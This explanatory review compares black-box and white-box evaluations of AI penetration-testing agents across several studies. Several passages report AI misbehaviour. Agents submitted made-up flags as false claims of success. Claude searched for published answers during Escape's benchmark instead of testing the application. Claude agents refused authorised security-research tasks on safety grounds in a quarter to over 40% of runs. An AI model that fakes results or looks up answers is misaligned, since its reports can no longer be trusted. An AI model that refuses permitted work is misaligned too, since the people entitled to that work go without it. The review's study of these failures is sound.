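# Black-box and white-box evaluation of AI agents for finding security flaws

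## What black-box and white-box testing mean

Companies search their software for security flaws, or pay someone else to, so that they can fix the flaws before an attacker uses them. Language models now do a growing part of this work. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) covers two papers on such systems from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from 2026 up to June. Like human testers, the models can do black-box or white-box tests. In a black-box test, they can only interact with the running system from outside. In a white-box test, they have its source code, the text programmers write that determines what the program does.

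For *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, David and Gervais (2026) built 20 deliberately flawed programs. One is a 22-line Python web service that returns the details of an account, and they tested AI systems on it in black-box and white-box versions. In the black-box version, the tester has only an address ending in an account number and the server's responses. It can suspect from the number that the server returns any account to anyone who asks, but it has to send a request to find out. In the white-box version, the tester also has a read-only copy of the code, where it can see that the part that fetches the account doesn't check who is making the request. The live service was reachable in both versions, so the only difference was whether the tester could see the code.

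The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone do what its security rules should prevent. A request that returns a stranger's account is an exploit, a working demonstration that someone can use the vulnerability. Someone reading the code can find the flaw without producing an exploit. Someone testing from outside tends to do both at once, because the reply that reveals this flaw also proves that it can be used.

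Both positions are common in practice. In *GPT-5.5*, written for XBOW, a company that sells automated tests of live websites, Ziegler (2026) observes that attackers usually see a system from outside, while customers who order a test often supply their code. Such a test is called a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system and report its flaws. The term does not specify how much the tester knows about the system. The entry *penetration testing* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes one definition in which testers mimic real-world attacks and another in which they may use all available documentation, including source code and manuals. A source-code audit is a narrower job in which the tester looks for flaws by reading the code, without the running application.

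### Agents, harnesses and validated findings

A comprehensive penetration test by people costs 2,500 to 50,000 dollars, and about 71% of projects have to fit into one week, according to Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*. This is much of the reason for giving the job to an agent, a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, running it with tools and reading the result before choosing the next. In *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, David and Gervais (2025) describe their own system, MAPTA, as having a goal (a proven exploit against the target), a limited set of tools, the output from those tools, a working memory, and rules for when to stop, such as a cap on cost. Earlier systems lacked this loop. PentestGPT, one of the first, could reason about an attack, but a person still had to run the commands and report the results, according to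 He and colleagues.

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and limits, and it strongly affects scores. Peng and colleagues ran 13 open-source frameworks on one set of black-box challenges, with the same model, DeepSeek-Chat v3.2, in each. One framework scored 42 and another 83. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and a table that lists only model names is incomplete. In *Mythos for Offensive Security*, Ziegler (2026) distinguishes the two when he describes Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, which XBOW's staff tried both in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and in XBOW's own agents. XBOW sells a harness and so has an interest in showing that harnesses matter, but the results from Peng and colleagues, a university group, also support that view.

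Agents also report successes that never happened. Many test targets contain a flag, a secret string that an agent should be able to read only after exploiting the flaw. Eight of the 13 frameworks that Peng and colleagues tested submitted a made-up flag at least once, and using stronger models did not eliminate the problem. Most of the better studies therefore require validated findings, which are reported flaws that a separate check has confirmed by their effect on the system. XBOW passes a case only if its system finds a working exploit within 80 actions. MAPTA has a dedicated validation agent that runs the candidate exploit and looks for evidence that it worked, such as a change in the system's state or access to protected data.

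The requirement matters more for some flaws than for others. One of the 20 programs in the David and Gervais set is a short C program that can write past the end of a block of memory. When agents could see the code, they named the right type of flaw in all 15 runs but never proved it. The same runs would therefore score 100% on correct diagnoses and 0% on validated findings.

The check can wrongly accept or reject a finding. When XBOW (2025) tried agents built on GPT-5, the agents occasionally produced cases of cross-site scripting (a flaw that lets an attacker's script run in another user's browser) that the company's validator accepted by mistake. David and Gervais acknowledge in their MAPTA paper that a check by execution can also reject a real flaw that would appear only with the system in a different state. A validated finding is therefore strong evidence of a flaw, though not quite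 proof.

### Two permissions under one name

NIST defines *black box testing* as testing that assumes no knowledge of the internal structure of the thing being tested, and *white box testing* as testing that assumes “explicit and substantial knowledge” of it. Neither definition specifies whether a white-box tester may also interact with the running system, and researchers have handled this differently. In the 20-program study, white-box agents could also access the live service. For MAPTA's white-box tests, researchers ran copies of open-source projects in an isolated environment, so the agents had a working system but not one that anyone was using. Peng and colleagues describe white-box testing as mainly code auditing. White-box scores from designs this different do not measure the same ability.

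It is clearer to treat access to source code and permission to interact with the running application (live access) as separate. An owner can grant both, either one alone, or neither. In XBOW's evaluation of Mythos Preview, for example, testers gave models the live site alone, the code alone, or both.

| Source code | Live access | What the agent can do | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Send requests and study the replies | Black-box test, or grey-box test if the agent also has accounts or documentation |
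| Yes | Yes | Read the code and try out suspicions on the running application | White-box test with live access |
| Yes | No | Read the code | Source-code audit (white-box test without live access) |
| No | No | Read what is public about the application | No test |

The last row is empty for a web application because the application runs on its owner's server. But with software that people install on their own machines, a tester can have the compiled program without its source code and analyze how it works, which is called reverse engineering.

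Having the code without access to the running application makes some flaws harder to find, because not every flaw is in the code. Ziegler gives the example of an application that uses an outside component in an unsafe way, even though each may be safe alone. Other flaws come from how an administrator has configured the server. XBOW's business is testing live sites, so it has a commercial interest in making this point, but I know of nobody who disputes it.

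Grey-box tests are in the table's top row. NIST calls this *focused testing* and defines it loosely, as testing that assumes “some knowledge” of the internal structure. Peng and colleagues associate grey-box tests with simulating insiders, people with legitimate access. Check Point's *What is Gray Box Testing?*, an explainer from a security vendor, describes a tester who has documentation but not the full source code. In all three descriptions, the tester has inside information short of the code. For the account service, that information might be two ordinary user accounts and a description of who may see what. The tester can then log in as one user and check whether the other's details come back, knowing from the description that they should not.

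The boundary with black-box testing is not sharp. An account that any visitor can open for free is hardly inside information, and many tests called black-box provide some inside information. MAPTA received a description of each challenge along with the address in its black-box trials. Such a description can save an agent most of the search if it hints at the type of flaw, but reveals very little if it is vague.

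### What a tester without the code still sees

“No source code” means no access to the server's code. Part of a web application runs on the owner's servers, and the visitor's browser downloads and runs the rest. Anyone who opens the page can read the code that the browser downloads.

The part of a web application that runs in the browser can be informative. *Review Webpage Content for Information Leakage*, a section of a widely used testing guide from the non-profit security foundation OWASP, lists what developers leave in it: comments about how the application works, internal network addresses, the locations of hidden administration pages, and occasionally passwords. Developers usually compress browser code, which makes it hard to read. Some also publish a source map, a file that links the compressed code back to the original, which lets an outside tester read that part of the program much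 as its developers wrote it.

MAPTA's black-box agents cannot read the server's code, so they have to infer flaws from the application's replies, its error messages and the time it takes to answer. An error message may name the database behind the site. If one input gets a slower reply than another, the server may have done extra work processing the first one.

The label "black-box" or "white-box" describes what the tester is given, not whether the code is secret. XBOW's benchmark consists of open-source applications, but its black-box version withholds their code from the tester.

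### Miss rate, odds of discovery and false positives

Measuring how well an agent finds flaws requires knowing how many there are to find. XBOW runs its agents on open-source applications frozen at versions with known vulnerabilities. Ziegler explains that XBOW's main measure is the miss rate, the share of known flaws that the agent fails to find. Testers cannot calculate a miss rate on a live system because nobody has a full list of its flaws, so they can only count the flaws the agent finds.

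Suppose a benchmark has 100 known flaws and an agent finds 80. The miss rate is 20%. The odds of discovery are the share found divided by the share missed, here 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. In general, if the agent finds a share *h* of the flaws,

odds of discovery = *h* / (1 − *h*).

Suppose one agent finds 80 of 100 flaws and a better one finds 90. The share found rises by an eighth, the miss rate halves, and the odds of finding a flaw more than double, from 4:1 to 9:1. All three figures describe the same ten extra flaws, so a company selling the better agent can choose which to report. Ziegler argues that the odds are often more instructive than the success rate. This is reasonable for an agent that already finds most flaws, because the customer should worry about the ones it still misses. But when an agent finds nearly every flaw, finding one more can change the odds greatly. An agent that finds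 98 of 100 has odds of 49:1, and one more flaw raises them to 99:1.

Neither measure includes false positives, which are reported flaws that are not flaws. An agent that reported every page of an application as vulnerable would be useless despite having a miss rate of zero. If the agent in the example submitted 100 reports and 80 described real flaws, the other 20 were false positives that somebody has to spend time checking.

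Reading code without running it makes this kind of error more likely. In SQL injection, for example, a database treats a visitor's input as a command. The David and Gervais paper on MAPTA notes that code can contain the pattern typical of this flaw and still be safe, because another part of the program filters the input or because the database account lacks the necessary rights. Validation removes many such reports, but it is less effective when a flaw depends on what the designers intended. A sequence of steps that seems to get around a permission check may be exactly how the business wants the application to work. False-positive rates also vary by type of flaw. In tests for flaws that expose files on the server, XBOW reported a false-positive rate of 18% for an earlier agent and zero for its GPT-5 agent, which made almost twice as many findings.

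### Zero-days and known flaws

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about and so has had no chance to fix. NIST defines a *zero day attack* as an attack that exploits such a vulnerability. A known flaw, also called an n-day or one-day, is a publicly disclosed vulnerability. It remains dangerous as long as some systems run without the fix.

Benchmark authors sometimes use "zero-day" more loosely. They need to know where the flaws are to score the agent, so they often use flaws that are already public, and they call the setting zero-day when they tell the agent nothing about the flaw. The related work that David and Gervais review includes agents that exploited one-day vulnerabilities and, later in 2024, teams of agents in a "zero-day setting". A flaw in such a benchmark may have been in public databases for months, and a model may have read about it in training.

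Agents do find zero-days in the ordinary sense, mostly outside the scored benchmarks. MAPTA's agents found 19 vulnerabilities in ten popular open-source applications, and ten of the 19 were awaiting a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities when the paper appeared. After a week of using Mythos Preview on open-source software, XBOW's testers had "quite a few" new vulnerabilities to disclose. The source code was available in both cases, but a flaw doesn't have to be found that way to count as a zero-day. An agent can also find an unknown flaw from outside, using only the application's responses.

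## How source code changes the search for a flaw

David and Gervais describe security auditing as the same process with or without the source code, in which an agent gathers evidence, forms a suspicion, tests it and decides whether it has proof. But an agent with the code can also work out what the application would do in situations it never tries. Learning from the application's replies and reasoning from code are different skills, and a model may be better at one than the other.

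The 22-line account service is too small to show the difference well, because the tester starts at the address of the faulty function (a part of a program that does one job). Suppose the same flaw is in a bank's customer portal with 200 functions. Every function except the one that fetches old account statements checks who is asking before it returns anything.

### Searching from outside

An agent without the code starts by mapping the portal. It follows links, opens forms and records every address it finds. If the bank shows the statements page only to long-standing customers and the agent has a new account, the agent won't find that page. Peng and colleagues describe black-box testing as blind exploration with extremely limited feedback. The blindness does the most harm at this step, because an agent can't test a function it doesn't know about. O'Reilly's *Finding Vulnerabilities in Source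 Code*, a chapter in a security handbook, points out that anyone can download the code of open-source components, so an agent that recognises one can still read that part of the application.

If the agent does find the statements page, it still has to guess what might be wrong with it. The page could mishandle unusual input, reveal too much in an error message or fail to check permissions, and it would look the same in each case. A permission problem is a sensible guess because "broken access control", the category that includes missing permission checks, came first in OWASP's 2021 and 2025 lists of web security risks, according to Auth0, a company that sells login software.

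To test the guess, the agent can compare two accounts, as in the grey-box test of the account service. On a live site, both accounts should belong to the tester, because a successful test on someone else's account would expose a real customer's data. El Hajj Chehade, Hantke and Stock built a black-box tool for this type of flaw, and they say that such ethical and legal concerns had kept researchers from studying the flaw on live websites.

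Then the agent has to interpret the reply. A refusal means that the function checks permissions, at least for that request, while another customer's statement means that it doesn't. Many replies are ambiguous. An empty page might be a refusal, or the other customer might have no statements. Flaws that let one customer change another's data are even harder to detect, because the reply may be just a confirmation whether or not anything changed. *BACScan*, a paper from Fudan University on detecting broken access control from outside, notes that earlier methods judge by the similarity of replies and can detect only unauthorised reading.

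After a refusal, the agent has to decide whether to persist or try something else. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* tells developers to check permissions on every request, because an attacker needs only one missed check. So 199 refusals don't prove that the last function checks permissions. In this portal, the agent would be right to persist, even though the refusals suggest that the developers were careful, which is a reason to spend the remaining effort on another kind of flaw.

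### Searching from the code

With the code, the agent can start from the program's list of the addresses it answers, which includes all 200 functions, whether or not any page links to them. For each function, the agent traces where the account number comes in, where the program looks up the record, and whether anything in between compares the record's owner with the person logged in. The statements function stands out because it lacks this comparison, which the other 199 make. Human reviewers do much the same. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021), a NIST report, recommends picking out small, risky pieces of code, typically under 100 lines, and checking whether each requires authorisation when it should.

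Even with the source code, a missing check is harder to spot than a dangerous instruction. Auth0 distinguishes technical flaws such as SQL injection, which follow recognisable patterns in code, from logical flaws such as authorisation failures. To notice a missing check, a reader has to know that it belonged there. David and Gervais's results fit this. With the code, their agents solved seven of the ten web programs in all 15 runs. The three they sometimes missed all lacked a safeguard. One was the account service (11 of 15 runs), one failed to check permissions on individual records (8 of 15), and one had no protection against requests that another website triggers in an administrator's browser (8 of 15).

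Once the agent has a candidate, it has to confirm it, and the code can be misleading at this step. OWASP recommends tools that let developers set permission checks for the whole application instead of adding them to each function. In a portal built that way, none of the 200 functions would contain its own check, and all of them might be safe. The agent would have to find the central rule and work out whether the statements function is an exception to it. If the agent also has live access, it can send a request to test whether the flaw is real. According to Black and colleagues, an advantage of tests that run the program is that they produce few false positives, if any.

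### What each setting hides

An agent that sees only a function's behaviour can miss a flaw even after finding and testing the function. Suppose the statements function checks permissions except for statements from before 2015, when the bank changed its systems. An outside tester who tries recent statements gets a refusal every time and has no reason to think that older ones are different. A tester who reads the code could see the exception, which might take up one line.

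The code can't show everything either:

- **Configuration.** An administrator may have given every customer the rights of a bank employee. The permission check then works exactly as written and lets everyone in. Black and colleagues exclude configuration files and file permissions from their definition of software, while calling them vital.
- **Dependencies.** The portal may rely on an outside library that refuses access by default. OWASP warns that such defaults can change without the developer's full knowledge, so an update could remove the protection while the bank's own code stays the same.
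- **Deployment.** A server in front of the portal may block the statements function completely, which would make a real flaw in the code impossible to use from the internet. The reverse also happens. O'Reilly's *Vulnerability Discovery* notes that some vulnerabilities result from unexpected behaviour when an application runs in a different environment.

The division is imperfect because developers often keep some configuration files with the code, but an agent that reads those files still has to assume that the live system uses them. Ziegler recommends using both kinds of access by finding a lead in the code, probing the live site to see how the weakness appears there, and then building the proof. He also reports that agents' performance fell more when they lost the live site than when they lost the code, even on flaws entirely in the code, though XBOW has a commercial interest in this result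 because it sells tests of live sites.

### A simple model of the search

To produce a validated finding, an agent has to reach the faulty function, guess the flaw and prove it. This gives a simple model:

chance of a validated finding = chance of reaching the faulty function × chance of guessing the flaw once there × chance of proving it.

This example uses invented models and numbers. Model A is better at reading code, and model B is better at exploring.

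| | Reach | Guess | Prove | Validated finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with code | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| B, with code | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.61 |
| A, without code | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| B, without code | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

A does better than B with the code but worse without it, although A is better at guessing the flaw in both settings. With the code, both models reach nearly every function, so B's skill at exploring no longer gives it an advantage. Without the code, B reaches 1.6 times as many faulty functions as A (0.8 / 0.5), which outweighs A's 1.2-fold advantage in guessing (0.6 / 0.5). A test that makes one step equally easy for all models therefore ranks them by the other two steps.

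Some tests remove steps altogether. In the white-box half of *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), the model has to judge whether a single function is vulnerable. This measures how well it guesses that a flaw exists, but not whether it can reach the flaw or prove it.

The order doesn't have to reverse, since A would win in both settings if it were also the better explorer. A reversal requires models with different strengths, and one general ability may determine performance on all three steps, so that the model that reads code best usually explores best too. The formula doesn't show whether this is the case, only that a white-box ranking isn't enough to establish a black-box one.

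### Where the model falls short

Multiplying the chances is exact only if each one is measured among the cases that got through the earlier steps, so researchers who measure the steps separately can get the wrong result. Suppose that half the flaws are easy, with a chance of 0.9 at both reaching and guessing, and half are hard, with a chance of 0.1 at both. The average chance at each step is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25. But the agent gets through both steps for 81% of the easy flaws and 1% of the hard ones, which is 41% overall. Multiplying the averages understates its ability because the flaws it reaches are mostly ones that it can also recognise.

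The steps also overlap. The agent uses a suspicion to decide where to look next, and it can return to the map after a failed proof. Without the code, guessing and proving often happen together, as they do with the account service. In the study by David and Gervais, agents with the code named the right type of flaw in 250 of 300 runs and proved it in 201 of those, or 80%. Agents without the code proved the flaw in all 98 runs in which they named it. This doesn't mean they are better at proving flaws, because the 49 unproved diagnoses all came from four C programs in which no agent without the code ever named the flaw.

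An outside agent can also get stuck at the last step. Peng and colleagues gave agents a black-box challenge built on a publicly known vulnerability. In about 57% of runs, the agents matched the target to the correct public entry but could not build a working exploit. Using 0.8 for proof in every row of the table is therefore a simplification, since the real figure depends on the kind of flaw and on which flaws the agent reaches in each setting.

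The model also covers only one attempt, while a long run allows several. If an agent has a chance *p* of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Without the code, three attempts would raise B from 0.32 to 0.69 and A from 0.24 to 0.56. If A were fast enough to make five attempts in the time B made three, A would reach 0.75 and overtake B. Which model looks stronger can therefore depend on the budget as well as on whether the models have the code.

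Real attempts are far from independent. David and Gervais compared a single agent with three that worked separately on the same target, keeping the best result. The share of validated findings rose from 33% to 53% without the code and from 68% to 75% with it. If the attempts had been independent, the shares would have risen to about 70% and 97%. Extra attempts added more without the code, where there was more left to find, but in both settings the agents tended to fail on the same targets. Seven of the 20 programs went unsolved in every black-box run, so more attempts of the same kind would probably not have helped much there.

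Giving agents more attempts may not change their ranking either. In *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), a comparison of penetration-testing agents, combining three runs nearly doubled the share of known flaws that one setup found but left the ranking of the setups much the same. Some other setups accumulated so many false positives that repeated testing might be impractical.

### Predictions

The model makes several predictions that experiments can test:

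- The code should help most with flaws that are hard to reach or guess from outside. Two of the programs with missing permission checks hint at this. For the account service, where agents start at the right address and the account number suggests the flaw, they succeeded in 11 of 15 runs with the code and 10 of 15 without it. For the service that failed to check individual records, where users can write many different queries to one address, the figures were 8 and 3. With so few runs, these results are only suggestive.
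- If agents without the code fail mainly at reaching and guessing, telling them what the flaw is should recover much of the lost score. If they fail mainly at proving, it should make little difference. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, tested this by giving agents the result that their own reconnaissance should have produced.
- If models differ in their strengths, their order should change between settings more than it does between repeated runs of the same setting. If one general ability drives every step, scores should fall without the code but the order should mostly stay the same.
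- Taking the live application away from an agent that has the code should reduce its validated findings more than its plausible reports. The loss should be greatest for flaws in configuration and deployment, where the code may contain nothing to report.

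## Experiments that vary what the agent knows about the same target

To find out how much source code helps an agent, researchers have to test the agent on the same target with and without the code, using the same tools and scoring. Any other change can create a difference or hide one. David and Gervais tested agents on 20 programs, half of them web services written in Python and half network services written in C, which proved much harder. Access to the code raised the share of runs with validated findings from 4.7% to 46.0% for the C programs and from 60.7% to 88.0% for the web services. Comparing a white-box test of the C programs with a black-box test of the web services would wrongly suggest that agents do better without the code, since 46.0% is lower than 60.7%.

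Differences in scoring and in the harness can mislead just as badly. Agents with the code named the right type of flaw in 83.3% of runs, and agents without it proved a flaw in 32.7%, a gap of 51 points. The gap is 34 points if both groups have to prove the flaw. Agents under a central planner with the code and teams of three independent agents without it both succeeded in 53.3% of runs, so comparing these two harnesses would suggest that the code makes no difference.

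A paired design avoids these errors, but it restricts which flaws researchers can study. Both versions of a target have to be solvable, so David and Gervais included only flaws that a tester can reach from outside. The comparison therefore excludes flaws that nobody would find without reading the code, so it may understate how much access to the code helps.

### Six hundred runs on 20 small programs

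David and Gervais mainly wanted to compare ways of organising agents. They tried five arrangements with three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2) on 20 programs in both black-box and white-box settings, for a total of 600 runs. Each program has one main flaw, and each of these flaws is of a different type. An automatic checker that doesn't use a language model decided whether each run had produced a validated finding of the known flaw.

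The agents succeeded in 201 of 300 runs with the code (67.0%) and 98 of 300 without it (32.7%). In terms of odds:

odds with the code = 201 / 99 = 2.03

odds without the code = 98 / 202 = 0.485

odds ratio = 2.03 / 0.485 = 4.2

Access to the code therefore multiplied the odds of a validated finding by about 4.2. This number depends heavily on the mix of programs, and is 4.8 for the web services alone and 17.4 for the C programs alone. The overall ratio is lower than both because it is calculated from averaged success rates, and averaging easy programs with very hard ones understates how much the odds changed within each group. The 4.2 figure describes these 20 programs together, so it shouldn't be applied to other software.

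The runs were also short, averaging about two and a half minutes of the 30 allowed, and all 600 together cost 41 dollars in model fees. Successful runs typically took 88 seconds with the code and 115 without it. The black-box figure therefore describes quick attempts, not the exploration a human tester might do over several days.

### Which flaws depend on the code

The loss varies greatly between types of flaw. The table gives the number of validated findings in 15 runs for each program that at least one agent solved.

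| Flaw | Program | With code | Without code | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading past the end of a list in memory | C | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Number too large for the space reserved for it | C | 13 | 1 | 12 |
| Input treated as formatting instructions | C | 15 | 4 | 11 |
| Privileged password written into the program | C | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| User can choose where the program writes a file | C | 10 | 0 | 10 |
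| Login token accepted without checking its signature | Web | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Imported document can pull in outside content | Web | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Cross-site scripting | Web | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Input run as a system command | Web | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| No permission check on individual records | Web | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Input treated as part of a page template | Web | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| No protection against requests triggered by another site | Web | 8 | 5 | 3 |
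| Faulty rules for a money transfer | C | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Account service that returns strangers' details | Web | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| SQL injection | Web | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Download of files outside the permitted folder | Web | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The two flaws that the agent finds just as well with less information are in a login function and a file download function. A tester looking for either kind of flaw would check that function first, and the service's address includes the function's name. The agent can therefore guess the flaw before sending a request, and the service's reply shows whether the guess was right.

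At the other extreme, the privileged password is easy to find in the code because it is written there. An agent without the code has to guess it, and none succeeded. The login token is a less extreme case because an agent without the code can find the flaw if it thinks to test for it. However, a service that doesn't check signatures works normally for honest users, so its ordinary behaviour doesn't suggest the flaw.

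Losing access to the code hurts agents more on the C programs than on the web services, perhaps more because of how the agents reach each program than because of the language or memory errors. A web service's address contains a word such as "search" or "import", but the C services offer only a numbered port, so an agent without the code has to work out which commands the service understands before it can look for a flaw. Agents without the code also missed the password and the file location in every run, and neither has anything to do with memory errors. Giving agents a description of each service's commands would show how much of the loss comes from having to work them out, but David and Gervais didn't test that.

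The table leaves out the four C programs whose flaws no agent proved, with or without the code. In the other six, agents succeeded in 8% of runs without the code and 77% with it. So the code helped agents reach and guess the flaws in the C programs, but in four of those programs it didn't help them prove the flaws.

### Whether the setting changes the order

David and Gervais write that rankings "are not stable" between the two settings, citing the rise from 32.7% to 67.0% as evidence. That rise shows that having the code makes the task easier, but not that the order changes, because every arrangement could gain the same amount. Their results for each arrangement are a better test of their claim.

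| Arrangement | How it works | With code | Without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent agents | Each works alone, and the harness keeps the best result | 75.0% | 53.3% |
| Two branches | One tests a planner's first suspicion and the other tests an alternative | 71.7% | 31.7% |
| Single agent | Lists its suspicions and tests them in turn | 68.3% | 33.3% |
| Voting | Three agents vote, and the harness tests the winner and, if that fails, the runner-up | 66.7% | 25.0% |
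| Central planner | A planner lists suspicions and a specialist tests only the first | 53.3% | 20.0% |

The rankings with and without the code differ only in the order of second and third place. Each percentage comes from 60 runs. With the code, the two branches succeeded in 43 runs and the single agent in 41. Without the code, the two branches succeeded in 19 and the single agent in 20. Different outcomes in three runs would have been enough to remove both differences.

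David and Gervais also estimated how much the results depend on their choice of programs. They drew 10,000 random samples from the 20 programs, allowing repeats, and recalculated the scores each time. With the code, 95% of the results fell between 50.0% and 85.0% for the single agent and between 53.3% and 88.3% for the two branches. Without the code, the ranges were 16.7% to 51.7% and 15.0% to 48.3%. These ranges overlap too much to establish that the single agent and the two branches change order when the code is withheld. The other nine of the ten possible pairs keep their order, so the ranking in the table seems mostly stable.

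The gaps between arrangements depend on whether the agents can see the code. Three independent agents outperformed one by 20.0 points without the code (95% range 8.3 to 33.3) and by 6.7 points with it (0.0 to 15.0). The extra agents also made up for a larger share of the single agent's failed runs without the code (12 of 40) than with it (4 of 19). Voting and the central planner lost the largest share of their successes when the code was withheld, each keeping only 37.5%. This would be expected of designs that test only one or two suspicions, since agents have less information to get the first ones right without the code.

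This matters more to a buyer than the swap in the middle of the table, because three independent agents cost 14 cents per validated finding, averaged over both settings, while a single agent cost 6. The improvement from using three agents is large enough to be worth paying for when they don't have the code, but it is small and might be due to chance when they do.

The study provides much less evidence on whether the setting changes which *model* looks strongest. With both settings combined, Kimi K2 succeeded in 52.0% of runs, GPT-5.2 in 50.0% and Claude Opus 4 in 47.5%. David and Gervais show each model's results by setting in a heat map, but their tables and text compare the models only on the combined results. A reversal in the heat map would be weak evidence anyway, because each model has only 100 runs per setting and chance could easily produce a gap of four or five points between equally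 good models. The models are also old by the field's standards, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several successors to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.

### What such small programs leave out

The 20 programs are between 15 and 44 lines long, which could make the measured effect of having the code too large or too small. A model can consider every line of such a short program, so the code gives it nearly complete knowledge of the program. In an application with hundreds of thousands of lines, the agent has to decide what to read and may never open the file with the flaw, which would reduce the advantage of having the code.

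Agents without the code started at the faulty service's address. In a large application, they would have to search for that service, which would increase the advantage of having the code. David and Gervais added two larger programs, of about 10,500 and 12,900 lines, but they kept those 60 runs out of the main results and say that two programs are too few to change their conclusions.

The prompts may also have favoured the agents with code. David and Gervais took them from MAPTA, which uses them for auditing source code, and made the black-box version by replacing phrases that refer to the code. None of the replacements they list removes an instruction to explain why each section of code was or wasn't a problem. A prompt written for outside testing from the start might have produced better black-box results, but the wording seems unlikely to account for much of the 34-point gap.

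### A paired test on real Android applications

A newer study of real applications found a far smaller effect. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 13 open-source Android applications, the most popular of which have over 10 million downloads. In one version of the test, the agents had the application file that a phone installs, which a tool had obfuscated to make its code hard to read. In the other, they also had the source code. The agents attacked each application both as a malicious app on the victim's phone and as a remote user with an ordinary account on the application's server. One application has no server, so each agent had 25 tasks in each version.

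The researchers wrote 495 hidden checks to score the results. Each check covers something the application should guarantee, for example that no other app can change the location a phone reports to a home-automation server. An agent got two attempts of up to two hours at each task and passed if either attempt broke at least one guarantee.

| Agent | Tasks passed with the application file only | Tasks passed with source code as well |
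|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 6 |
| All | 36 of 125 (28.8%) | 41 of 125 (32.8%) |

The odds ratio is only about 1.2. No agent overtakes another when they are given the code, although GPT-5.5 catches up with GPT-5.6 Sol and passes Claude Opus 5, with which it was tied. The differences are only one or two tasks, so they can't rule out a modest change in order, but they show no sign of a large one.

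Source code may help more than this result suggests. Agents can reverse-engineer the application file, so even the version without source code isn't strictly black-box. The pass mark also doesn't capture the full benefit, because an agent passes once it breaks one guarantee, however many flaws it could have found. When Zhang and colleagues traced the successful exploits to particular flaws, they counted 12 distinct flaws without the source code and 17 with it. Agents exploited seven of these only with the code and two only without it.

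Refusals and different harnesses complicate the comparison between models. The two Claude agents, whose scores didn't change, were also the only ones that refused to continue on safety grounds. Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 25.0% of its runs and Claude Opus 5 in 42.4%, although both had the access that Anthropic gives to verified security researchers. An agent that stops can't benefit from better information. The Claude agents also ran in a different harness from the other three, so each result in the table reflects both the model and its harness.

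### A vendor's test in both settings

*Modern AI-powered Pentesting Tools In-Depth benchmark* is by Escape, a company that sells an automated testing system called Cascade. In mid-2026, Escape compared Cascade with Claude Opus 4.8 running without a dedicated harness, testing each with and without access to the source code of four web applications. These were Juice Shop, a well-known training application with deliberate flaws; Duck Store, which Escape built for the test; and two real open-source applications, the feedback tool Fider and the photo gallery Photoview.

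| Application | Claude without code | Claude with code | Cascade without code | Cascade with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice Shop | 23 | 24 | 36 | 49 |
| Duck Store | 18 | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Fider | 7 | 7 | 26 | 28 |
| Photoview | not reported | 8 | 12 | 28 |

These are counts of findings that Escape judged to be real, not shares of a known total. On the three applications with results in both settings, Claude found 48 flaws without the code and 48 with it. Across all four applications, Cascade found 93 without the code and 125 with it, and half of that increase came from Photoview.

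Perhaps Claude was not making much use of the code. An agent that loses track of a large application, or stops after an hour with a handful of findings, won't find more just because it has more to read. Escape draws a similar conclusion and credits its harness with about four times as many findings on the two real applications. But Escape is wrong to say that only the harness differed, because Cascade sends different steps to different models. The comparison shows that Cascade found more than Claude Opus 4.8 alone, but not how much of the difference came from the harness and how much from the extra models.

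Escape's own figures don't support its further claim that the code revealed no serious flaws that Cascade had missed without it. With the code, Cascade's count of high-severity findings rose from 14 to 15 on Duck Store and stayed at 4 on Fider and 7 on Photoview. Even where the counts were equal, the flaws may have differed. The figures do suggest that most of the additional findings were less serious, though Escape assigned the severities itself.

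Escape benefits commercially if companies conclude that a model alone isn't enough, and the claim about serious flaws will appeal to customers who don't want to share their code. But Escape also sells a version of Cascade that reads the customer's code, so it has no obvious reason to play down what the code adds.

Escape built the Duck Store application so that no model could have memorised its flaws, but during the run it saw Claude searching for published write-ups instead of testing the application. Elsewhere, Escape counts Duck Store among the applications whose answers are public and says the model got hold of them. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, but either way Claude's scores on Juice Shop and Duck Store may partly reflect answers it remembered or looked up.

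This could also explain why the code made so little difference there. A model that knows where the flaws are doesn't need the code to find them, so published answers raise the black-box score more than the white-box score and narrow the gap. The code of Fider and Photoview is also public, so an agent that can search the internet could read it during a test that is supposed to withhold it. Escape doesn't mention any measure to prevent this.

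### Giving agents the result of reconnaissance

Researchers can also vary an agent's knowledge without showing it any code. Yu and colleagues split a black-box test into reconnaissance, in which the agent has to identify the flaw, and exploitation. Each target system had a vulnerability listed in a public catalogue under an identifier. If an agent failed to name the right identifier, the researchers supplied it and let the agent continue. They tested five open-source agents, all using the model Gemini 3 Pro, on the same 50 vulnerabilities in 250 trials.

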